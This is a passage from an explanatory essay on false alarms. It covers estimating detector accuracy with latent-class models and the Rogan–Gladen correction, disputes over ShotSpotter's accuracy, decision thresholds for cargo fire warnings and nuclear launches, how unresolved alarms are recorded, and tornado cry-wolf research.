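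*p* × *s*<sub>A</sub> × *s*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *f*<sub>A</sub> × *f*<sub>B</sub>

Solving the six equations gives an infection rate of 10% in the hill herd and 50% in the valley herd. Test A has a sensitivity of 90% and test B has a sensitivity of 80%, and both have a false-positive rate of 10%. The equations also have a second solution that swaps infected and healthy animals, but assuming that the tests are better than guessing rules it out.

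*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three conditions for this to work. The infection rate must differ between the herds, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent of each other among infected animals and among healthy ones. If the infection rates are the same, the second herd adds no new information, which leaves too few equations. Failures of the other two conditions are more dangerous because the calculation doesn't show them.

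The next table shows how the example changes if the vet applies the method anyway. In the third column, half of each test's false positives occur in animals that the other test also wrongly flags, perhaps because both tests react to a harmless relative of the disease. In the last column, the errors are independent, but both tests have a false-positive rate of 20% in the valley herd instead of 10%.

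| | True value | Estimate with shared errors | Estimate with unequal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, hill herd | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Infected, valley herd | 50% | 53% | 64% |
| Sensitivity of A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Sensitivity of B | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| False-positive rate of A | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| False-positive rate of B | 10% | 5% | 9% |

When the tests share errors, the vet mistakes many of the joint false positives for infections. The tests then look at least twice as good at clearing healthy animals as they are. The vet would think 80% of the hill herd's positives on test A were real, when only 50% were. These wrong estimates reproduce the observed counts exactly, because six unknowns can fit six quantities, which leaves no data to check the estimates against.

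Using more tests reduces the number of populations needed. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of a tapeworm, *R* tests require at least *R*/(2<sup>*R*−1</sup> − 1) populations, so two tests require two populations and three require one. Four tests in one population yield 15 independent quantities for 9 unknowns, and the analyst can use the other six to look for shared errors.

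*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide beforehand where to look for dependence between them. It also notes that independence often fails, because tests may measure the same substance or may all do better on severe cases. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, two of the four tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms to the equations that allowed those two tests' errors to be correlated.

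The other conditions can also fail in practice. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* set out to compare slaughtered livestock with live animals, but the two groups had similar rates of infection, so it merged them and relied partly on prior assumptions about one test's accuracy. This is reasonable, but the estimates then depend partly on those assumptions. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that all such estimates depend to some extent on the model.

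For alarms, a second population with a different base rate is easy to find, but its harmless cases may also differ, which could change the error rates. Huang and colleagues tested a detector of market announcements whose error rates stayed the same from one set of dates to another. A gas alarm's error rates would probably change if it were moved from a bedroom to a paint shop.

### Turning alarms into a base rate

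Once somebody has estimates of sensitivity and false-positive rate, the number of alarms reveals roughly how common the danger is. The precision formula already contains the share of cases flagged, *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*. Solving that for the base rate *b* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

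*Specificity* is 1 minus the false-positive rate, so the numerator subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate. The denominator adjusts for the dangers the detector missed.

Suppose that a detector flags 1.5% of cases and has a sensitivity of 80%. The result depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
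| 99.5% | 1.3% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.63% | 34% |
| 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | −0.64% | impossible |

If the specificity is 99%, about a third of the alarms are real. If it is 98.5%, false alarms account for all of them, and there may be no danger. Sensitivity matters much less. With the specificity at 99%, assuming a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80% raises the estimated true rate only from 0.63% to 0.85%.

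A negative estimate shows that at least one input is wrong or that chance has affected the counts. Replacing it with zero hides this.

Few laboratories could tell a specificity of 99% from one of 98.5%. If a detector gives 10 false alarms in 1,000 known harmless cases, its false-positive rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. That range covers everything in the table from 67% of alarms being real to none. Test cases slightly easier than those in the field would have the same effect. For a rare danger, spending money on additional harmless test cases will therefore usually improve the estimate more than spending it on additional dangerous ones.

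The correction also applies only to groups of alarms. It can show that about a third of them are real, but not which ones. Because it assumes a stable detector, it can't determine whether an instrument works at all.

### ShotSpotter and the missing gunshots

People disagree about what counts as an error for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that American police forces use to detect gunfire. Software picks out loud bangs, and an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police. This should take less than a minute, but the sound is over by then, so officers can only look for traces of what caused it.

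SoundThinking says ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, citing an audit it commissioned, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). Other investigators looked at what the police found: the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* of its ShotSpotter contract (2024), and Ramjee and Wong's *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (2026).

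| Source | Alerts | Result | What the count depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics | 270,367 across all clients in 2022 | 0.36% false | A client reports that no gunfire occurred |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 50,176 from January 2020 to May 2021 | 9.1% linked to gun crime | Police file a report of an offence that probably involved a gun |
| New York City Comptroller | 940 in June 2023 | 13% confirmed, 5% unfounded, 82% unconfirmed | Police find physical evidence, video, a victim or a witness, make an arrest, or have a 911 call |
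| Ramjee and Wong | 5,853 in Detroit from February 2018 to November 2022 | 13.6% led to a recovered gun, 0.03% to an arrest | Police recover a gun or arrest somebody |

The vendor's 0.36% is the share of alerts that clients reported as false, so it is a claim about precision. A false-positive rate usually means the share of harmless bangs that lead to an alert. The 97% figure also counts as errors any gunfire that the system missed, dismissed or placed more than 25 metres away. Both figures include an error only if a client reports it and SoundThinking reviews it and agrees.

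An officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell whether somebody fired a gun and left or a car backfired, so he has no error to report. Even an officer who finds spent fireworks may not report the error. If only one false alert in 50 led to a report, a reported rate of 0.36% would mean that 18% of alerts were false. In New York, officers judged 5% of the June 2023 alerts to be unfounded, about 14 times the rate that Edgeworth Economics found nationally. The comparison is rough, because it uses one city in a month when fireworks are common, but it suggests that police recognise more false alerts than they report.

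Edgeworth Economics considered under-reporting by assuming that the clients who reported least had the same reporting rate as the client at the 10th percentile, and that all the extra reports were false alerts. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that a few clients who report unusually little are not distorting the average, but comparing clients with each other cannot reveal whether most of them miss or ignore most false alerts. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also argue that the vendor's figures lack reasonable scientific rigour.

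SoundThinking adds in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that officers would soon stop trusting a system that kept sending them on pointless calls. Officers might lose trust this way, but only if they could tell which calls were pointless. New York's police also have other reasons to like the system, including faster responses and a more precise location than a 911 call provides.

Critics often treat an alert as false if the police found nothing. SoundThinking rightly objects that a gunman may pick up his shell casings, witnesses may leave or refuse to talk, and officers may arrive late or search briefly. EFF (2021), a digital-rights group, quotes Chicago's deputy inspector general as saying that her office's report was not about technological accuracy.

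The Chicago count has errors in both directions. It includes offences such as illegal gun possession, so an officer who stopped an armed man near the site of a backfire would have added to the apparent successes. It also includes every homicide, though about a tenth of the city's homicides in 2020 were not fatal shootings. In the other direction, the police recorded no outcome for 16.6% of the alerts, and leaving those out raises the share linked to gun crime from 9.1% to 10.9%. EFF mixes up these two figures by giving 9% as the share among alerts with a recorded outcome. The total also includes some alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates.

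New York's three categories are better, because *unconfirmed* separates unresolved alarms from false ones. Yet the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) quotes Brad Lander, then the comptroller, as saying that "false positives" send officers out to backfires and other noises nearly 87% of the time. His own auditors had found that for only 5% of alarms, and the cause of the other 82% was unknown. SoundThinking (2026) reports 200,876 alerts in 2025. Depending on the definition, about 1,000 of these were false (by the company's usual figure of 0.5%) or about 175,000 (by Lander's).

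If the officers classified what they found correctly, between 13% and 95% of the New York alerts were real. The Rogan–Gladen correction can narrow this range by treating the police search as an imperfect test. If searches never confirm a shooting that didn't happen, the share of real alerts is 13% divided by the chance that a search after real gunfire finds evidence of it. About 26% of alerts are real if that chance is 50%, and about 52% if it is 25%. Nobody has measured that chance, and the New York police do not track whether later evidence confirms an alert.

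SoundThinking instead argues that the alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, since it includes a recording. An outside expert could usefully listen to that recording without knowing what the company had decided. But the company's reviewer already used the recording to issue the alert, so it cannot also corroborate the alert. Using it for both would be another case of the experimenter's regress.

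The same circularity affects a statistic that supporters often cite, that residents report only about 12% of gunfire to the police. The gunshot count behind it came from ShotSpotter's own data. If many of those alerts were false, there was no gunfire to report, and the true share is higher. Among New York's confirmed shootings in June 2023, 73% had a 911 call. That figure probably overstates the share of gunfire that residents report, because a 911 call can help confirm a shooting.

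Using 911 calls as the second test in the Hui–Walter method would not solve this either. Fireworks can cause both false alerts and mistaken calls, so the errors are not independent. Duke University's Wilson Center could not compare the accuracy of alerts and calls in Fayetteville, North Carolina, because the data did not show how often officers had verified either.

New York's contract used a formula that doesn't distinguish false alerts from real ones. It divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus the confirmed shootings that the system missed or dismissed, and requires the result to be at least 90%. In Manhattan in July 2022, there were 95 alerts and 18 missed or dismissed shootings, which gives 84%. Another 67 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90%. A fairer measure would count only confirmed shootings in both the numerator and the denominator. If 20%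 of Manhattan's alerts were confirmed that month, as in the city as a whole, the system caught about 19 confirmed shootings and failed to report 18, for a sensitivity of about 51%.

A proper test would use known answers. Police could fire guns at recorded times and places, and set off fireworks at others, without telling the people who review the recordings. They could also send officers who don't know about the test to search afterwards, to measure how often a real gunshot leaves evidence that a search can find. Collins's objection applies here too, since a police officer firing into a bullet trap may leave different traces from a gunman who wants to get away.

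The equivalent of a time shift would be to send officers to similar streets where no alert had sounded. Any shell casings or illegal guns they found there would show how often a search "confirms" an alert by accident. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in 2024. CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand* reports that the city plans a pilot to evaluate the accuracy of gunshot detectors before it buys another system, but has given few details of how it will do this.

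## Deciding what to do before the question is settled

A police dispatcher cannot wait for a pilot study before deciding whether to send a car to a gunshot alert. Deciding whether to act on an alarm, unlike deciding whether to believe it, requires weighing the harm each possible mistake would do as well as the evidence. A householder who thinks her carbon monoxide alarm is probably false should still go outside, because half an hour in the garden is a minor inconvenience compared with even a slight chance of death.

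People who treat whether an alarm is true and whether to act on it as one question tend to get one of the answers wrong. They may feel obliged to call the danger likely because they have decided to act, or feel entitled to do nothing because they think it unlikely. It is better to say "this is probably false, and we are leaving anyway", because that gives an accurate estimate to whoever has to make the next decision.

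### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability, after the alarm, that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of a needless response and *M* the cost of ignoring a real danger. Somebody who responds expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *F*, and somebody who ignores the alarm expects to lose *p* × *M*. Responding is cheaper on average when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

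*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is a thousand times *F*, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If *M* and *F* are equal, it is 50%.

*M* is the loss that responding would prevent, which may be much smaller than the loss the danger would cause. If a response works only half the time, *M* is half as large, and the threshold, if it was low, roughly doubles. If the response would do no good even in a real emergency, *M* is zero and no probability of danger justifies responding.

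Combining the threshold with Bayes' rule shows how strong an alarm has to be to justify a response. Suppose that a danger has odds of 1 to 100,000 before the alarm, and that *M* is a thousand times *F*. A likelihood ratio just above 100 is enough, although the danger still has a probability of only about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio would have to be above 100,000 to make the danger more likely than not.

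### Smoke alarms in cargo holds

Airline pilots routinely act on alarms that are probably false. Most airliners carry baggage below the cabin floor, where nobody can go during the flight, and a smoke detector there sets off a warning in the cockpit. Blake (2000), in *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*, counted these warnings for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Blake searched the reports that airlines had to file for every fire alarm in flight, real or false, and the accident records of the FAA and the NTSB. An alarm counted as false if there was no fire in the hold, even if the detector had responded correctly to another kind of particle.

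Over the last five years of the study, there were 200 false alarms for every verified case of smoke or fire, and the ratio was rising. The figure is rough, partly because no year had more than two verified cases, and one more or one fewer would change it considerably. In one of the two cases from 1998, the smoke came from the smoke detector itself. The count of false alarms came from airlines' reports and the count of verified cases from accident records, and Blake could not tell how complete either source was. If airlines reported only half of their false alarms, the true ratio was 400 to 1.

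A follow-up study covered 2002 to 2011. Slides on the study, the International Fire & Cabin Safety Research Conference's *Research into Fire Smoke or Fumes Occurrences on Transport Airplanes* (2016), give 4 fires in about 800 warnings, again 1 in 200. The full report, the FAA's *Research Into Fire, Smoke or Fumes Occurrences on Transport Airplanes* (2017), lists three or four cargo fires in inaccessible holds and three more on the main decks of freighters, which would raise the rate to about 1 in 120. The problem continues. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B747 False Fire Warning Concerns* (2026) includes a cargo fire warning at 35,000 feet in November 2025.

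Flight manuals nevertheless tell crews to treat the warning as real. According to Blake, crews typically have to shut off the ventilation to the hold, release the extinguishing agent if the aircraft carries any, and land at the nearest suitable airport. One reason is that fire can spread quickly. AviationPros' *AC-120-80*, an article about FAA guidance from 2004, describes seven fires between 1969 and 1998 that became impossible to survive after 7 to 35 minutes. The guidance estimated that only a third of aircraft with hidden fires would reach an airfield before the fire was out of control.

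The other reason is that diversions are cheap compared with the loss of an airliner. In the late 1990s, the FAA accepted estimates of about $30,000 for diverting a narrow-body aircraft and $50,000 for a wide-body one. The estimates it collected for the later study range from about $1,400 to $76,000 for a narrow-body aircraft and from about $6,900 to $105,000 for a wide-body one, at 2016 prices.

The same study values each death prevented at $10.1 million, a figure based on US government guidance. If an airliner carries 150 people and diverting would save them all, *M* is about $1.5 billion. With *F* at $76,000, the threshold is about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance that the alarm is real is about 100 times that threshold. If diverting would save only a third of the people, the threshold would rise to about 0.015%, still far below 0.5%.

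Adding up the total cost leads to the same conclusion. With 200 false alarms for every real one, and $76,000 for each diversion, needless diversions cost about $15 million per real fire. They are worth the money if diverting saves an average of two lives per fire. This calculation leaves out the risks of landing at an unfamiliar airport, perhaps with a shorter runway and a smaller fire service, which Blake also counts against diverting. But those risks would have to be enormous to change the result.

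Diversions are a nuisance. In April 2013 a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight from Mumbai to Riyadh had to land in Oman after a cargo fire warning, and reached Riyadh nine hours late. AeroInside's *Saudia B772 near Muscat on Apr 21st 2013, cargo fire indication* (2013) reports that emergency crews found no fire, heat or smoke, and that the authorities suspected a load of fruit had triggered the warning.

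The FAA found that 59% of false warnings from inaccessible holds on passenger aircraft led to an unscheduled landing, compared with 26% of those from holds the crew could enter. The crew's ability to check the hold probably explains part of the difference. However, the accessible holds were all on regional aircraft, which make short flights, so the nearest airport was often the planned destination.

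### The cost of checking first

On 19 August 1980, a smoke warning for the rear hold sounded in the cockpit of Saudi Arabian Airlines Flight 163, about seven minutes after take-off from Riyadh. The Presidency of Civil Aviation's official *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982) found that the crew spent 4 minutes and 21 seconds confirming the warning. They turned back after the flight engineer went into the cabin and found a fire. (The FAA's *Lockheed L-1011* gives the confirmation time as 5 minutes and 20 seconds, which is about the whole time between the warning and the turn.) The aircraft landed 21 minutes after the warning, but nobody opened a door from the inside, and all 301 people on board died.

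If the crew had turned back immediately, they would have saved those five minutes and perhaps another five, because the aircraft had been flying away from the airport. That might not have been enough, and the Presidency of Civil Aviation puts more weight on what happened later, including the captain's failure to stop on the runway and order an immediate evacuation, and the poor training and equipment of the airport's rescue crews.

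The flight handbook told crews only to consider landing at the nearest suitable airport, which encouraged them to decide what they believed before acting. They could not rely on the detectors to help them decide. On the way back, the flight engineer tested the detectors, found them working and said that they indicated no smoke, although the back of the cabin was full of smoke. In a test fire after the accident, soot on a detector's lens stopped the alarm less than three minutes after it began.

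### When the response is the catastrophe

A mistaken nuclear launch cannot be called back and could start the war the officers feared, so *F* is comparable to the worst loss the warning system exists to prevent.

*M* is smaller than it appears. Launching does not stop the missiles already on their way, so the people they hit would die either way. An early launch mainly preserves the ability to retaliate, by getting missiles out of their silos before they are destroyed. If a country could retaliate later from submarines, *M* might be a small fraction of *F*. If *F* is 99 times *M*, the threshold for launching is 99%.

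In the earlier example, two strong alarms with independent errors raised the warning officer's estimate of an attack to about 45%. That is far more than a pilot would need to act, but far too little here, and a single doubtful report like the Soviet alarm of 1983 falls even further short.

Governments can change the threshold for launching before any alarm sounds. If all of a country's missiles are in vulnerable silos, an attack could destroy them all, so *M* is larger and the threshold is lower. Moving some of them to submarines raises the threshold and gives officers time to wait for better evidence.

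Less drastic steps can be justified even when the alarm is much less likely to be real. Starting the bombers' engines, as American crews did in June 1980, took little effort and would have kept the bombers available if the warning had been real. But it carried some risk, because an adversary who saw the preparations might have taken them for the start of an attack.

### Choosing among graded responses

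When several responses are possible, each one should have its own threshold. For a step that adds to a cheaper one, *F* is the extra cost if there is no danger, and *M* is the extra loss it would prevent if there is. This table does the calculation for a suspected pipeline leak, with invented costs:

| Response | Extra cost if there is no leak | Extra loss prevented if there is one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
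| Ring the emergency services and send somebody to look | $2,000 | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Also stop pumping for a day | $200,000 | $6 million | 3.2% |
| Also evacuate the nearby town | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |

A 1% chance of a leak justifies the phone call and the inspection, a 10% chance also justifies stopping the pumps, and neither justifies the evacuation. At Marshall, an alarm had perhaps a 1% chance of indicating a leak, so a call to the local emergency services would have been worthwhile on the first evening. If a failed restart then raised the chance of a rupture to 9%, a second restart would not have been justified at these costs.

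Even someone who strongly doubts an alarm can therefore take the least disruptive steps. In a case the NTSB describes, a flight attendant and an off-duty first officer told the captain there was smoke in the cabin. He was sceptical because an auxiliary engine had caused fumes on an earlier flight. He declared no emergency, although the floor above the hold was hot and soft, and he asked for fire equipment only after landing. His doubts may have been reasonable at first, but declaring an emergency would have caused very little disruption even if he had been right.

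Steps that can be undone should also come early. The crew of Flight 163 could have turned towards Riyadh as soon as the warning sounded and sent the flight engineer into the cabin on the way. If he had found a harmless cause, they could have resumed the journey, having lost only some time and fuel. Releasing the extinguishing agent is different because it can't be undone, and the crew may need the agent later.

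Some steps are valuable mainly because they produce evidence. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, considered doctors who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

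Suppose that needless treatment costs 10 units of harm and failing to treat a sick patient costs 90. Without a test, the threshold for treatment is 10%. Now add a test that itself costs half a unit, detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. The three choices have these average costs:

- Withholding treatment costs 90*p*.
- Treating immediately costs 10(1 − *p*).
- Testing first costs 0.5 + 9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), for the test itself, the sick patients it misses and the healthy ones it wrongly sends for treatment.

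Testing is the best choice when *p* is between about 1.2% and 49%. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being ill should therefore test first, even though 30% is above the 10% threshold for treating when no test is available.

This assumes that the patient can safely wait for the result. If the delay would halve the benefit of treatment, the range of probabilities in which testing first is best shrinks to between about 2.4% and 15%. If the delay would destroy about 88% or more of the benefit, testing first is not the best choice at any probability.

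Anyone who decides to gather more evidence therefore needs a deadline, which should be the latest time the response could start and still work. After that, waiting has the same effect as deciding to do nothing, and whoever is in charge should say so openly. If a fire could become unsurvivable in 15 minutes and the nearest airport is 20 minutes away, the deadline had already passed when the alarm sounded. The crew should head for the airport at once and do any checking on the way.

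A step meant to help can also destroy evidence or make the danger worse. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in February 2006 the crew of a UPS cargo aircraft smelled smoke 20 minutes before the smoke warning came on. They had followed a checklist for clearing fumes, which increased the airflow. The NTSB concluded that the extra air supplied the fire with oxygen and thinned the smoke, making it hard for the crew and the detectors to detect. The checklist suited fumes from a harmless source, but the crew did not yet know whether they had a fire.

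### The objection from extreme stakes

The formula seems to imply, absurdly, that people should act on every alarm about a danger that could kill everybody on Earth, however bad the detector is. The threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), approaches zero as *M* grows, and for such a danger it is practically zero for any ordinary response. Pascal's wager has the same structure, since it holds that an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile even if God is very unlikely to exist.

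Part of this is correct. Cargo smoke alarms are nearly always false, and crews are right to act on them because *M* is so much larger than *F*. A very low threshold is reasonable when the response does little harm and somebody can estimate how much harm the danger would do.

If one response to an alarm is worth making, a thousand equally good ones are too. So the common objection that somebody who follows the rule will respond to thousands of false alarms does not refute the rule on its own. But later responses are often worse than the first. A fire brigade that sends every engine to a false alarm has none left for a fire across town, and people who have evacuated twenty times for nothing may be slow to leave the next time. *F* should include whatever a response uses up, and it will usually grow as responses become more frequent.

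The harm that responses can do is a more serious problem for the objection. Suppose that a response costs a fixed amount *c* and also has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Then *F* is *c* + *qM*, and the threshold becomes

(*c* + *qM*) / (*c* + *qM* + *M*)

As *M* grows, *c* stops mattering, but the threshold never falls below *q*/(1 + *q*), because higher stakes also increase the expected harm from responding. If the response has a 1% chance of causing an equal catastrophe, it is not justified for a danger with a probability below about 1%, however high the stakes. A needless diversion has a tiny *q*, so this limit hardly affects pilots. For a nuclear launch, *q* may be close to 1, which would make the threshold at least about 50% even if launching would prevent the entire loss.

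Finally, the figures for *M* may be little better than guesses. For an airliner, *M* comes from the number of people aboard and a value that officials also use for other decisions. The margin is so wide that a tenfold error would not change what the crew should do. Nobody has comparable figures for an unprecedented danger, and whoever supplies the largest number can dominate the result. Suppose a committee gives a 99% chance that *M* is a thousand times *F* and a 1% chance that it is a million times *F*. The average is then about 11,000 times *F*, so giving the speculative figure a weight of 1% lowers the threshold elevenfold, from 0.1% to 0.009%.

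The probability may be just as uncertain. Multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by a trillion deaths gives an expected loss of a thousand lives, but the result is meaningless if either number could be wrong by a factor of a million.

It helps to calculate how large *M* would have to be to justify responding. For a danger with a probability of 0.01%, responding is worthwhile only if *M* is more than about 10,000 times *F*. People can then argue about whether *M* is plausibly that large, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value. They should do this before an alarm sounds, for the same reason that they should settle in advance how often a broken detector would fire.

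They should also use the same *M* for their other decisions. An organisation that says a missed danger would be a million times as bad as a false alarm should already have paid for a better detector. In aviation, NASA has developed one that senses carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide as well as smoke particles. FlightGlobal reports that it gave no false alarms in tests under conditions that set off existing sensors. If the organisation hasn't bought a better detector and uses its enormous *M* only to justify a response it already favoured, its spending is a reason to doubt the figure.

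## Recording false positives and unresolved alarms

After the aircraft lands or the family goes back indoors, someone has to record what the alarm was. People use these records to estimate how common the danger is and how often the detector is wrong, so a mistake can mislead them for years.

The record should use the same three verdicts that can end a search for a spurious source: *real*, *spurious* (with a demonstrated cause) and *unresolved*. An unresolved alarm should keep that label after the investigation closes. Some large organisations have no permanent category for unexplained alarms and count them as false.

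### Where the unexplained alarms go

For sites that hold the government's nuclear material, the US Department of Energy defines a *false alarm* as one whose specific cause is unknown but which is not an attempt to defeat the detection system. Guards can sometimes rule out an intruder without finding the cause, for example if a camera shows the whole fence and nobody is there. Without such evidence, an alarm of unknown cause may have been an attempt to defeat the system, which the definition excludes.

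The US Department of Energy's technical standard *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016) uses the category "unresolved" only for alarms still under investigation. An alarm that remains unexplained after the investigation fits the standard's definition of a false alarm, which is one whose specific cause is unknown. Yet the standard also says that whoever identifies the cause of an unresolved alarm should reclassify it as false. The false alarms can therefore include some that a technician traced to a loose connection as well as some that nobody ever explained.

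The department cares less about the labels because it uses the counts mainly to find failing sensors and to keep guards from losing confidence in the system. Unwanted alarms damage that confidence whatever their cause. This approach is sensible for maintenance, but it makes the counts unsuitable for estimating how often intruders test the fence.

Like the department's definition of a false alarm, one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes the words "no apparent cause (reason unknown)". American weather forecasters count a tornado warning as false if nobody can confirm that a tornado occurred, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The usual false alarm figure of about 75% of tornado warnings may therefore include warnings for tornadoes that touched down where nobody saw them.

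Suppose that of 100 alarms, 5 prove real, investigators trace 60 to harmless causes, and 35 remain unexplained. If the record allows only "real" or "false" and the unexplained alarms are entered as false, it shows 5 real alarms and 95 false ones, for a precision of 5%. If all the unexplained alarms were real, precision would be 40%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Leaving out the unexplained alarms gives 5 out of 65, or about 8%, but this is correct only if they are real as often as the others.

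An estimate of how good the investigators are can narrow the range. If they can explain 80% of spurious alarms, the 60 they explained imply about 75 spurious alarms in total. That accounts for only 15 of the 35 unexplained ones, so the other 20 were real, and precision is 25%. Other success rates give very different answers:

| Share of spurious alarms that investigators can explain | Spurious alarms in total | Precision |
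|---|---|---|
| 63% | 95 | 5% |
| 70% | 86 | 14% |
| 80% | 75 | 25% |
| 90% | 67 | 33% |
| 100% | 60 | 40% |

The two-verdict figure of 5% is therefore right only if investigators leave more than a third of spurious alarms unexplained. The calculation also assumes that the 60 explanations are correct. If investigators accept an innocent explanation without testing it, as Enbridge's staff did at Marshall, even 40% may be too low.

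With only two verdicts, too little investigation can look like a fault in the detector. Suppose a manager reads the 5% figure and halves the effort spent on investigations. The danger is as common as before, but investigators now confirm half as many real alarms and explain half as many spurious ones. Of the next 200 alarms, they confirm 5, explain 60 and leave 135 unexplained. Recorded precision falls to 2.5%, which seems to justify even less investigation. With three verdicts, the manager would see unresolved alarms rise from 35% to about 68% and could tell that the investigations had got worse.

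In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation of health and environmental risks. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that it was absent. Only four qualified: a feared corn blight, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the American swine flu scare of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks. Another third were unresolved, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

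Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with missed dangers, but their count cannot establish this. They took their 88 cases from critics' complaints, so finding 4 false positives among them does not measure how often regulators are wrong. Their definition of a false positive also excludes any alarm that regulators ignored. For example, they do not count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, so the warning was false, and some parents acted on it.

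### Choosing the right repair

A record should also include the kind of false alarm, because different kinds need different fixes. If a loose connection set off a fence sensor, a technician should repair the connection. If a fox set it off, the sensor worked properly, and an identical replacement would react to the next fox. The site instead needs a different type of sensor, a better sensor position, or a camera that lets guards tell a fox from a person. The Department of Energy calls an alarm like the one caused by the fox a *nuisance alarm*, and notes in its standard that too many of them may mean the site has the wrong sensor for its surroundings.

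Some alarms look false because the response worked. Suppose a householder hears a carbon monoxide alarm, switches off a boiler with a blocked flue and opens the windows. The fire crew then measures a normal carbon monoxide level. The alarm was correct, and the boiler needs repair. If the crew records a false alarm, the householder may replace a good detector and switch the boiler back on.

Averting a danger removes the evidence that would prove it was real, so it helps to look at places where nobody responded. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire American population, but only about 40 million of 200 million people received the vaccine. The feared epidemic never came. The vaccine is unlikely to have prevented it, since 160 million people were still unprotected, so Hansen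 and Tickner seem right to call the alarm a false positive.

An alarm is harder to check when almost everyone acts on it. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. In 1978 American regulators required producers to use less nitrite and to add a substance that blocks the reaction. A year after an inspection programme began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Two critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". But clean bacon after the change is no evidence that the earlier bacon was harmless, and because almost every producer made the change, there was little untreated bacon left for comparison.

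### Do false alarms stop people responding?

Many officials worry that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore a real one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this *cry-wolf effect* in laboratory experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one design, volunteers went through three successive warnings of an electric shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so Breznitz added time pressure in the next experiment. He reported fairly strong and reliable effects of false alarms across the experiments.

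An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms because the experimenter controls them. But a volunteer waiting for a shock has little except earlier warnings to judge by, whereas a family that hears a tornado siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour. A mistake could also kill the family.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different *false-alarm ratios*, the share of warnings that forecasters recorded as false. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They found that the benefit of earlier warnings was about as large as the harm from false alarms. Forecasters therefore could not expect to save lives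 by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

Casualty figures do not show who took shelter. Forecasters may also score more correct warnings as false in thinly populated areas, where fewer people are around to see a tornado. If people there also live further from a hospital or a solid shelter, more will die for reasons unrelated to lost trust in warnings. A regression can adjust for such differences only if somebody has measured them.

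Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. In their regression, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing.

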